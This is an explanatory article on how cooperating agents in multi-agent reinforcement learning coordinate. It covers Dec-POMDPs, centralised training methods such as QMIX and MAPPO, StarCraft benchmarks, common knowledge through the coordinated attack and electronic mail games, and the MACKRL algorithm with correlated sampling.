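# How decentralised agents coordinate in multi-agent reinforcement learning: common knowledge, explicit messages and implicit sharing

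## Why is it hard for separate agents to act as a team?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a car or a unit in a computer game. After each step, the agents receive a number called the reward. Each agent adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, to collect more reward over time. In the cooperative case, all agents earn the same reward. Researchers study this case because it fits fleets of self-driving cars, drones, sensor networks and traffic routing, where one operator can state a goal for the whole system but each machine must choose its actions in real time using its own sensors.

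Agents with the same goal can still choose actions that conflict. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to pass, but they may step to the same side because each one's best move depends on what the other is about to do. Learning agents have the same problem, and usually each of them also sees a different part of the environment.

### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein set out in 2002. In the version given in Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), the environment has a state s that the agents do not see directly. At each step, all agents act simultaneously, each agent i choosing an action aᵢ, and these choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The environment then moves to a new state s′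 with probability T(s, a, s′), the team receives a single reward R(s, a), and each agent receives its own observation oᵢ, with probabilities that depend on a and s′. The process runs for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or indefinitely, in which case a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The team aims to maximise its expected total reward.

One observation rarely reveals the state, so it usually pays an agent to remember. Its action-observation history hᵢ is the list of everything it has done and seen so far, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. The word "decentralised" comes down to one equation:

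π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The left side is the probability that the team plays joint action a when its members hold the histories h = (h₁, …, hₙ). Each factor on the right depends on only one agent's history. An agent therefore cannot react to something that only a teammate has seen, and two agents cannot base their actions on the same coin toss unless both see how it lands. If every agent saw the whole state, this restriction would not make the team worse off, because each agent could work out the best joint action and play its own part, given an agreed way to break ties.

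Planning for several agents is much harder in theory than planning for one. Finding the best policy for one agent that sees the state takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. For one agent with partial sight, the time is essentially exponential. The problem for several cooperating agents with partial sight (a Dec-POMDP) is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. The difficulty comes from how quickly the number of possible policies grows. After five steps, an agent with three actions and two possible observations per step could have seen any of 2⁵ = 32 observation sequences, and its policy must name an action for each. That gives 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, possibilities for one agent at that step alone, and a second agent squares the number. These complexity results are for the worst case, and practical methods settle for good policies rather than optimal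 ones.

### Learning alone and learning jointly

The simplest way to train a team is independent learning, which Tan studied in 1993. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This needs no communication and extends easily to large teams. But the teammates are learning too, so the environment keeps changing from each agent's point of view. An action that earned a reward because the partner did its half stops earning it once the partner tries something else. In independent Q-learning, each agent estimates the long-run value of its own actions. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this procedure is not guaranteed to converge even with unlimited exploration, whereas ordinary Q-learning is.

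Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) observed in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* that decentralised agents often have to ignore useful observations, because acting on them would make their behaviour harder for teammates to predict. They consider this problem most severe in independent learning.

Joint-action learning, which Claus and Boutilier described in 1998, treats the team as one large agent whose action is the joint action. Because there is only one learner, the problem of changing teammates disappears. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a central controller that keeps the histories of all agents and uses them to choose every action, which turns the task into a single-agent problem. The controller needs every agent's observations at every step, so it depends on a fast, reliable channel.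 The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the size of the team. In the StarCraft battles described below, a living soldier can move in four directions, stop, or attack one of the enemies. Five soldiers facing six enemies have up to 11 actions each, which gives up to 11⁵ = 161,051 joint actions. Twenty-seven soldiers facing thirty enemies have up to 35 actions each, which gives up to about 5 × 10⁴¹ joint actions.

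### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Most current work combines centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use any information, including the full state, every agent's history and the weights of every network. After training, each agent acts using only its own history. Amato traces the idea to theories of team decision-making from the 1950s and adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined it. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the most commonly applied approach.

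This approach assumes a central trainer. Li, Jin and colleagues (2020) object in *F2A2* that such a trainer must gather data from all agents, that its load rises steeply with the number of agents, that it is a single point of failure, and that many real systems don't have one. These objections matter less for agents that learn in simulation before acting in the world.

Nearly every newer method is compared with a few algorithms of this type. One of them, QMIX, from Rashid and colleagues, gives each agent a network that estimates a value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each of its own actions. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into Q_tot, an estimate of the team's future reward, and training fits Q_tot to the shared reward. The mixing network's weights depend on the full state but are never negative, so raising any Qᵢ never lowers Q_tot (∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0). This means Q_tot is highest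 when each agent takes the action with its own highest Qᵢ. The agents therefore don't need the mixing network after training. However, QMIX cannot represent a team value in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment.

COMA and MAPPO work with a centralised critic. In an actor-critic method the actor is the policy, and the critic is a separate estimate of value that steers the actor's updates. Only training needs the critic, so it can use information that the actors will never have. COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, uses it to work out each agent's share in a result:

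Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(h, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, with the teammates' actions a₋ᵢ unchanged. A positive result means agent i's action was better than its average one. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) combines a central critic with an update rule that clips each change to the policy to keep learning stable. Its counterpart IPPO, which goes back to *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), uses a critic with only local information.

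A central critic helps less than one would expect. Amato explains that agents learning at the same time from the same data follow the same expected gradient whether the critic is central or separate for each agent, and a central critic tends to make the updates noisier. A critic that sees only the true state can also mislead the agents. Amato's example is Dec-Tiger, a classic problem in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and the agents can listen for unreliable hints before they open one. This critic has only two values, one for each position of the tiger. Its estimate cannot rise when the agents hear the same hint ten times, so training gives them no reason to listen.

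Most of these algorithms use a simpler method called parameter sharing. All agents run the same neural network with the same weights, so each agent's experience improves the policy they all use. The agents can still behave differently because their histories differ and the network usually receives the agent's identity number along with each observation.

### The StarCraft benchmarks

Many experiments in this field use battles from the video game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of 14 such battles. One agent controls each allied unit, sees only what lies within a radius of 9, can shoot within a radius of 6, and has no message channel. The game's scripted AI plays the enemy, and the score is the share of battles won. By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly all of them. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues,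 2022) then showed that on many maps agents could win a good share of battles while observing only the time step and their own identity number, because the armies and starting positions never changed. The paper's replacement benchmark, also called SMACv2, randomises unit types and starting positions for each battle and gives units their true sight and attack ranges. Agents that observed only the time step and their identity number learned nothing useful on any SMACv2 map.

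Agents still lose many SMACv2 battles. In *MAGIC* (2026), QMIX won 36.8% of five-against-five battles between Protoss units (Protoss is one of the game's three races), MAPPO won 47.5%, and the newest method won 66.5%. Scores also depend on things other than coordination. In *GARDEN* (2026), a team on a ten-unit SMACv2 scenario won 74.6% of battles with the standard reward and 83.6% with one designed by automated search. That experiment used SMAX, which re-creates these battles without running StarCraft.

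Researchers disagree about how much these battles test coordination under hidden information. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other agent neither knows nor can infer. They found little of this in SMAC, where units see further than they can shoot and all of them can see most of the relevant information. So they added a harder variant of SMACv2. At its strictest setting, only the first unit to spot an enemy can ever see it. QMIX and MAPPO nearly solved some of these maps when every unit could see the enemies in its range, but did poorly at the strictest setting.

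In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including SMAC and SMACv2. Memory reliably helped in only 43% of them. They tested two algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, and a better one might benefit from memory in more scenarios. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a newer method earned slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as often. The paper's explanation is that SMACv2's payoffs are nearly monotonic, and QMIX can represent monotonic payoffs.

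Agents that train together can also reach a high score by settling into fixed patterns that are easy for their teammates to guess. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four agents earn reward by guessing one another's simultaneous actions, and each sees only what its two neighbours did one step earlier. The best team scored 9.97, but teams of blind agents, which observed nothing, still scored 8.94 and 9.23 by using fixed patterns. Every type of team fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 when two of its four agents were replaced with others that followed their own rules. The same networks did learn to watch and remember when they trained from scratch beside partners whose action cycles started at a random point. The paper concludes that the tasks are more at fault than the learning methods, which seems fair on this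 evidence, though the game is very small.

### The two-door game

A smaller example makes the difficulty exact. A fair coin opens either the left or the right of two doors, and a sign shows which. Two robots each choose, at the same moment, to go left, go right or wait. Their shared reward is:

| What the robots do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both go to the open door | 10 |
| Both wait | 5 |
| Anything else | −10 |

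In half of the rounds, called shared rounds, both robots see the sign and each sees the other seeing it. In the other half, called private rounds, each robot independently sees the sign with probability 0.5. The game is a Dec-POMDP with a horizon of one step and nine joint actions. Its hidden information is meaningful in the sense of Ellis and colleagues, because one robot may have read a sign that the other needs.

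Now suppose that the robots cannot tell the two kinds of round apart. All that a robot has to go on is its view of the sign, which is "left", "right" or nothing. The best they can do is to go to the door they saw open and, if they saw nothing, to go left:

| Case | Share of all rounds | Average reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared round | 1/2 | 10 | 5 |
| Private round, both see the sign | 1/8 | 10 | 1.25 |
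| Private round, one sees it | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Private round, neither sees it | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 6.25. The zeros appear because a robot that saw nothing goes left, which is right half the time (+10) and wrong the other half (−10).

No other rule does better. We can check this by going through what the robots could do when they see nothing and choosing their other actions as well as possible in each case. If both wait, the best average is 5, which they get by always waiting. Going to the door when they see the sign and waiting otherwise yields only 4.375, because in a quarter of all rounds one robot goes while the other waits. If the robots that see nothing head for different doors, the best average is again 5. If one waits and the other goes to a door, it is 3.75. They reach 6.25 only if both head for the same door, which can be either the left or the right. Picking rules at random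 cannot help, because the result is an average of what the individual rules yield.

Under the rule above, the robots never wait, although in a private round waiting together would earn a sure 5 and the rule averages only 2.5. A robot that has read the sign cannot know that the round is private. It puts the chance of a shared round at 2/3 and the chance that its partner has also read the sign at 5/6, so it goes. A robot that saw nothing can work out that the round is private, since in a shared round it would have seen the sign. But its partner will not wait, so waiting alone would lose 10 every time. QMIX cannot represent this kind of payoff even when the open door is known, because the best action depends on what the partner does. With the left door open, going left is best if the partner goes left, and waiting is best if the partner waits.

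The robots can do better in three ways. First, they can base their joint action on common knowledge, which is the set of facts that both know, both know that both know, and so on. They then go together in shared rounds and wait together in private ones. Second, they can send each other learned messages over a dedicated channel, so that a robot that missed the sign still finds out which door is open. Third, they can share information implicitly, without a channel. One robot can move first while the other treats that movement as a clue, or a robot can work out from its own view what its partner must be able to see.

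## What is common knowledge, and when can agents have it?

Suppose both robots in the two-door game have read the sign in a private round, and it says "left". Both know which door is open, but neither can count on the other, because neither can rule out that its partner saw nothing. In a shared round, each robot also sees the other read the sign, which removes that doubt. The door's position is then common knowledge, whereas in the private round both robots merely know it.

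Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, made this difference exact. An agent knows a fact φ if φ is true in every situation that fits what the agent has seen so far. For a group of agents:

- Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ.
- E²φ means that everyone knows that Eφ holds, and in general Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ).
- Cφ, common knowledge of φ, means that Eᵏφ holds for every k = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

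This is easier to check on a graph with a dot for every possible situation and a line between two dots if some agent's history is the same in both. Eᵏφ holds at a dot if φ is true at every dot within k lines of it, and Cφ holds if φ is true at every dot that any chain of lines reaches. In the private round where both robots read "left", robot 1 cannot rule out that robot 2 saw nothing, so a line leads to that situation. A robot 2 that saw nothing cannot rule out that the right door is open, so a second line leads to a situation where it is. Both robots know that the left door is open, but E² fails because that situation is only two lines away. In a shared round, the robots see the sign and each other together, which happens in no other situation, so no line leads elsewhere and it is common knowledge which door is open.

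Under this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from the information in its history, even if it never draws those conclusions. A neural network can therefore have common knowledge with its teammates without using it.

The higher levels sometimes determine what agents can do. Halpern and Moses show this with the muddy children puzzle, in which k children have mud on their foreheads and each child sees every forehead but its own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that it is muddy. Everyone says no the first k − 1 times, and the muddy children say yes the k-th time. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, Alice concludes from Bob's first "no" that he sees another muddy child, which must be her because she sees mud only on Bob.

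Without their father's announcement, the children would keep saying no forever, although both Alice and Bob could see from the start that somebody was muddy. Alice doesn't know whether she is muddy herself, so she has to allow that Bob may see no mud. In general, with k muddy children, the children have Eᵏ⁻¹ of the fact before their father speaks and need Eᵏ. Telling each child in private would not have helped, because each already knew that somebody was muddy.

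### The coordinated attack problem

A finite level of knowledge was enough for the children, but some tasks need more than any finite level. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses took from the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above a valley where the enemy is. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour for each trip and may be captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will.

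Suppose the messenger happens to get through every time. General A sends "attack at dawn", and B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, and B knows that A doesn't know, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but its sender can't tell that it arrived.

No number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some protocol did, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. This number can't be zero, because then B would not have heard of the plan. So there is a last message. Its sender doesn't know whether it arrived, and would therefore attack even if it had not. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must also attack without it. They would then attack after one fewer message, which is a contradiction.

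Halpern and Moses drew two general results from this. In any protocol that solves the problem, the attack is common knowledge at the moment it happens. And if any message may fail to arrive, messages cannot create common knowledge. The group has common knowledge only of what would have been common knowledge at that time if nothing had arrived. For example, if both generals can read the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, with or without messengers. Together, the two results mean that the generals never attack. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) describes a family of games that the players can solve if and only if they reach common knowledge of the state at a particular point; no finite level of knowledge is enough.

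Even if the generals don't need to attack simultaneously, no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. But if messages arrive with a known probability, the generals can make a joint attack very likely. Reinforcement learning agents maximise average return and don't need a guarantee, so the important question for them is how much a small remaining doubt lowers that return.

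### The electronic mail game

Without common knowledge, players who each look after their own payoff can lose everything they would gain from coordinating. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) turns the generals' problem into a game with payoffs. Two players each choose A or B, and chance decides which of two games they are in. Game a comes up more than half the time.

| | Both choose A | Both choose B | One chooses A, the other B |
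|---|---|---|---|
| Game a | M each | 0 each | 0 for A, −L for B |
| Game b | 0 each | M each | 0 for A, −L for B |

Because L > M > 0, B is a risky choice unless the partner is likely to choose it too. Only player 1 learns which game it is. If it is game b, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

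The argument runs up from zero:

- Player 1, with no messages sent, is in game a and chooses A.
- Player 2, with no messages sent, is most likely in game a too, and also chooses A.
- Player 1, with one message sent, knows that it is game b. Either the message got lost (probability ε) or it arrived and the reply got lost (probability (1 − ε)ε). The first case has a probability of 1/(2 − ε), which is more than half, and in that case player 2 has sent nothing and chooses A. Choosing B would therefore lose L more often than it wins M. Choosing A never brings less than 0, so player 1 chooses A.

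The same comparison applies at every later count, so both players choose A however many messages went through. If 1% of messages get lost, an exchange lasts a hundred messages on average, yet the players still miss the joint action that would earn each of them M. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, found that the result still holds when the timing of the messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet publicly in groups but never all at once.

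A team with one shared reward can do better. Suppose both players earn the sum of their payoffs, as agents in a Dec-POMDP would. Player 1 plans to choose B whenever it is game b, and player 2 plans to choose B after receiving at least one message. This plan fails only when the first message is lost, which happens in a fraction ε of the rounds of game b. If player 1 has sent one message and received no reply, switching to A would cause a mismatch whenever the message had arrived. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by switching as long as ε is below 2M/(2M + L), which is one half for M = 10 and L = 20. So a cooperative team can come close to the best result without common knowledge, with an occasional mismatch. A later section covers how much lost messages harm trained teams in practice.

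### Where common knowledge comes from

The simplest source of common knowledge is whatever every agent received before the start. Halpern and Moses compare it to the meaning of a red traffic light, which all licensed drivers share. For learning agents, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count the policies and a random seed as common knowledge. The seed is the starting number from which a computer generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Sharing it gets around one limit of decentralised policies, because two robots with the same seed can make the same random choice without communicating. If every agent knows a policy that uses only common knowledge and the seed, the actions it picks are also common knowledge.

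Public events are the other main source of common knowledge. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) explains how one event can produce infinitely many levels of knowledge. The event is a shared witness W that satisfies three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe that W happened, W indicates to everyone that φ is true, and W indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that W happened. In a shared round of the two-door game, W is the two robots reading the sign in plain view of each other. Given some assumptions about how the others reason, the higher levels follow by repeating the same step, and nobody has to think through each level separately.

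An event creates common knowledge only if it reaches everyone at the same moment. Halpern and Moses describe a channel that never loses a message but delivers it either at once or after exactly one second, and the receiver can't tell which. The sender has to wait one second to be sure that the message has arrived. The receiver, who may have got it instantly, has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows it arrived. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, so the two never reach common knowledge. If the delay were always exactly one second, or if the message carried the time from a clock that both could read, they would have common knowledge after one second.

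Physical clocks and networks always have some uncertainty of this kind, so strictly speaking no new fact becomes common knowledge in a real system. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, regard this as a flaw in the definition. They instead tie each agent's knowledge to an event in its own history. When A sends a message, it knows that B will know the fact on receiving it, and that B will then know that A knew this on sending it, and so on. The agents don't need to have this knowledge at the same time, so a message that is certain to arrive eventually does create common knowledge in this sense. The electronic mail game remains difficult because a message may never arrive. In a Dec-POMDP all agents act in the same time steps, so the timing problem doesn't arise in simulation, but it does when the policies run on separate machines.

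Agents can tolerate some unreliability if they all know its limits. Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, study n agents that must all choose the same value in the same round. The agents have synchronised clocks, messages arrive within a known time, and at most t agents crash. In a protocol called FloodSet, each agent keeps passing on the set of starting values it has heard of, and the agents can decide after min(t + 1, n − 1) rounds. If there are five agents and at most two may crash, they need three rounds. At least one of those rounds must pass without a crash, and after it all the surviving agents hold the same set. The generals have no such limit, since any number of their messages may fail.

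### Overlapping fields of view

Agents that can see one another often have common knowledge without any announcement. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues show this for a world of separate entities, such as agents, enemies and obstacles. An agent sees an entity either exactly or not at all. Whether it sees the entity depends only on the features of the two, such as their positions, and all agents know one another's range of sight. An agent that sees a teammate can therefore work out which of the entities in its own view the teammate also sees.

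Under these assumptions, if every member of a group sees every other member, the group's common knowledge is the set of entities they all see. Otherwise, its common knowledge about entities is empty.

In the paper's example, agents A and B see each other. A third agent, C, stands further off and sees both of them, but neither sees C. All three therefore know the positions of A and B. To find what is common knowledge, each agent keeps only the entities it knows the others also see. A can't see C, so it doesn't know what C sees, and its set for the group of three is empty. B's set is empty for the same reason. C can work out that A and B see each other, so its set is still {A, B}. On the next pass, C has to account for the two empty sets, and its own set becomes empty too, so the three agents have no common knowledge of any positions. As a pair, A and B do have common knowledge of each other's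 positions. C can work out that they do, but it has no common knowledge with either of them.

If all agents have the same sight range, as in SMAC, any agent that sees another is also seen by it. In SMACv2, sight ranges differ, so one agent can see another that cannot see it. An obstacle that blocks the view between two entities would also break the assumptions, because visibility would depend on a third entity.

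Adding members to a group can shrink its common knowledge but never expand it. A single agent, treated as a group of one, has its entire history as common knowledge. Larger groups can coordinate more actions but have less information to base them on. MACKRL, the algorithm that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built on these results, learns when agents should act in pairs and when they should act individually.

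### Noisy sensors

The field-of-view result fails when sensors make mistakes. If a robot's camera misreads one sign in a hundred, neither robot can be sure that its partner read the same word, even in a shared round. Each agent then has only its own belief about what the group commonly knows, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call probabilistic common knowledge.

Economists have a related idea called common p-belief, in which everyone believes a fact with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. Replacing knowledge with belief gives very different notions depending on which definition of common knowledge one starts from (*Approximate common knowledge revisited*, 1999). In the two-door game, if both robots have read the sign in a private round, each assigns probability ½ to its partner having read it too, so it is common ½-belief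 that both have.

Now suppose that each robot sees the sign in private rounds with some other probability s, and that the robots can tell private rounds from shared ones. If both wait, they earn 5. If each goes to the door it saw, or left if it saw nothing, they earn 10s² on average. No other rule beats the better of these two, so waiting is best until s reaches about 0.71. At s = 0.95 the robots earn about 9 by going, close to the 10 they would earn with common knowledge. As in the electronic mail game with a shared reward, a team loses little when its knowledge is nearly common.

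Agents with slightly different beliefs can still choose different actions when they pick at random. Suppose robot 1's belief leads it to choose "both go left" with probability 0.7 and "both wait" with probability 0.3, while robot 2's belief gives 0.6 and 0.4. If each draws its own random number, they choose differently 46% of the time. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues let both agents use the same random number between 0 and 1. Each agent lays its action probabilities end to end along that interval and takes the action on which the number falls. The robots then disagree only if the number lies between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10% of the time. With many actions this method isn't optimal, since a small difference in the probability of an early action shifts the segments of all later ones. A method due to Holenstein needs more computation but keeps the probability of disagreement to at most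 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two agents give to any set of actions.

### Knowing the partner's strategy

Agents with perfect sensors and perfect messages can still lack common knowledge of each other's decisions if they don't know how their partners turn information into actions. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, proved this for a small problem. Agent a starts with 0 and agent b with 1, and they must agree on one of the two numbers. They exchange their numbers over a reliable channel, so both numbers are common knowledge. Agent a then chooses the smaller number without announcing it. Its decision is common knowledge if and only if its strategy of taking the smaller number is common knowledge.

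The proof considers each level of knowledge in turn. If b doesn't know a's strategy, b can't tell whether a took the larger number. If b knows the strategy but a doesn't know that b knows it, then a can't be sure that b knows the decision. Likewise, if any higher level of knowledge about the strategy is missing, some level of knowledge about the decision is missing too.

Sierra Miranda and Studer also illustrate two of these levels with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, build stacks in ascending order and have few hints to give. Player a sees that b holds a 1 and that c, who plays after b, holds a 2. Player a could tell b about the 1, but a better move is to tell c about the 2. If b knows that a would do this only when b holds a 1, b plays the 1 and c follows with the 2, so one hint gets two cards played. Player b must know a's strategy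 to draw this conclusion, and a must also know that b knows it to risk the move.

Agents trained as one team can meet this condition by design. With parameter sharing, the same network chooses actions for an agent and its partner, and the designer can treat that shared strategy as common knowledge from the start. Agents trained separately can't assume common knowledge of each other's strategies, even if they see everything their partner sees.

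## How can agents act jointly on common knowledge?

Agents that run the same rule on the same input get the same result. If the input is common knowledge and the rule picks a joint action, each agent can work out that joint action alone and carry out its own part without any messages.

Suppose the robots in the two-door game can tell shared rounds from private ones, because in a shared round each sees the other reading the sign. They can then go to the open door together whenever its position is common knowledge, and otherwise wait together. This earns 10 in half the rounds and 5 in the other half, or 7.5 on average. When the robots couldn't tell the rounds apart, their best average was 6.25.

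Under this rule, a robot that has read the sign in a private round ignores what it read. Ignoring the sign makes sense if its partner reads it only half the time, but not if both robots nearly always read it. A good team therefore acts jointly in some situations and lets each agent use its own information in others. MACKRL, an algorithm by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, learns when to do each.

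### The policy tree

MACKRL arranges several policies, called controllers, in a tree. In the version that the team tested, the tree has three levels:

1. The pair selector divides the team into pairs. If the number of agents is odd, one agent stays on its own. The pair selector's only input is what the whole team commonly knows.
2. Each pair has a pair controller, whose only input is what those two agents commonly know. It either picks a joint action for both or delegates.
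3. Each agent has an individual controller, which uses the agent's entire action-observation history. It picks the agent's action if the agent has no partner or if the pair controller delegated.

Of agents A, B and C from the previous section, only A and B see each other. Suppose the pair selector, which has no positions to use as input, pairs A with B. Agent A runs the pair selector, finds that B is its partner, and then runs the pair controller on what A and B both see. If the result is "A attacks, B retreats", A attacks. If the result is "delegate", A runs its own individual controller.

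Agent B goes through the same steps and gets the same results, because each input up to that point is common knowledge between them. C runs the pair selector, finds that it has no partner and goes straight to its individual controller. Each agent follows only the branch of the tree that contains it. A never needs to know what C does, or what B does after the pair controller has delegated.

Because the pair selector can use only what the whole team knows, it can't always pair the agents with the most common knowledge between them. If a single agent is out of sight, the pair selector can't base its choice on who is standing next to whom. It might pair A with C, and their pair controller could then do little better than delegate.

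### Training the tree

During execution each agent follows one branch, but training needs the probability that the tree as a whole produces a given joint action. Several branches can lead to the same one. A and B may both attack because their pair controller chose it, or because it delegated and each decided to attack separately. For three agents, the total is

π(a | h) = Σ P(pair ij, k alone | c) × πₖ(aₖ | hₖ) × [πᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ | cᵢⱼ) + πᵢⱼ(delegate | cᵢⱼ) × πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) × πⱼ(aⱼ | hⱼ)]

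The sum runs over the three possible pairs of agents. The whole team's common knowledge is c, and the common knowledge of agents i and j is cᵢⱼ.

With only two agents, there is one pair, so the formula reduces to the part in square brackets. Suppose the pair controller picks "both left" with probability 0.45, "both right" with probability 0.45 and "delegate" with probability 0.1, and each individual controller picks left or right with equal probability. Both agents then go left with probability 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475. They go to different doors in only 5% of cases, compared with 50% if each agent tossed its own coin.

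MACKRL trains this joint policy with an actor-critic method. After each step, it changes the weights of all the controllers along the gradient

(r + γV(s′, a) − V(s, a⁻)) × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here r is the reward and V is a central critic, which estimates future reward from the full state and the team's previous joint action (a⁻ before the step, a after it). If the step turns out better than the critic estimated, the bracket is positive and the update makes the joint action more likely. The logarithm divides the credit among the branches in proportion to their contributions to the total probability. In the example above, about 95% of the credit for "both left" goes to the pair controller's joint choice (0.45 out of 0.475), and the rest goes to delegating. MACKRL doesn't use COMA's method of estimating each agent's contribution to a result, because it trains the whole tree as a single agent.

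The critic doesn't see the agents' histories. Schroeder de Witt (2021) notes in the thesis *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the standard proof that such training converges holds only if the critic sees them. Leaving them out may still work better in practice, since it can make the critic's estimates less noisy.

After training, every controller takes its most probable action, so each agent's action depends only on its own history. Separate networks could in principle represent the same behaviour, so the tree's advantage is that it makes good joint behaviour easier to find. Suppose both robots have learned to wait in shared rounds, and each tries going to the open door 10% of the time. A robot that goes finds its partner still waiting nine times out of ten, so it earns −8 on average, compared with 3.5 for waiting. Independently trained robots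 therefore learn not to go. A pair controller tries "both go" as a single action, and earns 10 the first time it does so.

### The number of pairings

Restricting joint actions to pairs keeps each controller's action space small. In the StarCraft battle 2s3z, each of the five units has up to ten actions, which gives up to 100,000 joint actions for the team. A pair controller has at most 10 × 10 + 1 = 101 options, including "delegate".

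Training has to sum over every way of dividing the team into pairs, and the number of ways is harder to control. It is 3 for three agents, 15 for five, 105 for eight, 10,395 for eleven (11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3) and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for twenty-seven.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deal with this by drawing a random subset of the pairings before training and letting the pair selector choose only from these. On 2s3z they compared all 15 pairings with subsets of five and of one, over 20 training runs each. Learning slowed gradually as the subset shrank. With a single pairing, the same two pairs stay together throughout and the fifth unit always acts alone. All pair controllers share network weights, so each pair can learn from the others' experience.

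### Choosing the same random action

During training, the controllers sample actions according to their probabilities, and a team may also want to do so afterwards. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025) notes that coordination policies require common randomness unless they are pure, meaning deterministic. Agents can meet this requirement by sharing a random seed.

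A shared random number also limits disagreement when noisy sensors give the agents slightly different probabilities. If one agent gives two joint actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5, they choose differently half the time with separate random numbers but only 10% of the time with a shared one. Always taking the most probable action can cause more disagreement than sampling with a shared number. If one agent's probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45 and the other's were 0.45 and 0.55, they would disagree every time.

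The general problem is called correlated sampling. Each agent must sample exactly according to its own probabilities, and the two must disagree as rarely as possible without communicating. For two actions, the shared number does this perfectly, since the disagreement can't fall below δ, the total variation distance, which is 0.1 in the example. With more actions, small differences add up. Take these two agents, whose probabilities are again only 0.1 apart in total variation distance:

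| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

When each agent lays its probabilities end to end, the extra 0.1 for action 1 shifts the boundaries from 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The agents disagree whenever the shared number falls between a boundary's old and new positions, which happens 30% of the time.

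Holenstein's method avoids this. It treats each action as a column of chips, each worth a probability of 0.01. Agent 1 keeps the bottom 10 chips of action 1 and the bottom 30 of each of the others, and agent 2 does the same with its own probabilities. Both use the seed to shuffle all the chips in the same way, and each plays the action of the first chip in the shuffled order that it kept. Each agent keeps 100 chips, and 90 of these are the same for both, so together they keep 110 different chips. If the first of these 110 is one they both kept, which happens 90 times out of 110, they choose the same action. The agents therefore disagree at most 18% of the time. The same count with a general δ gives the bound 2δ/(1 + δ).

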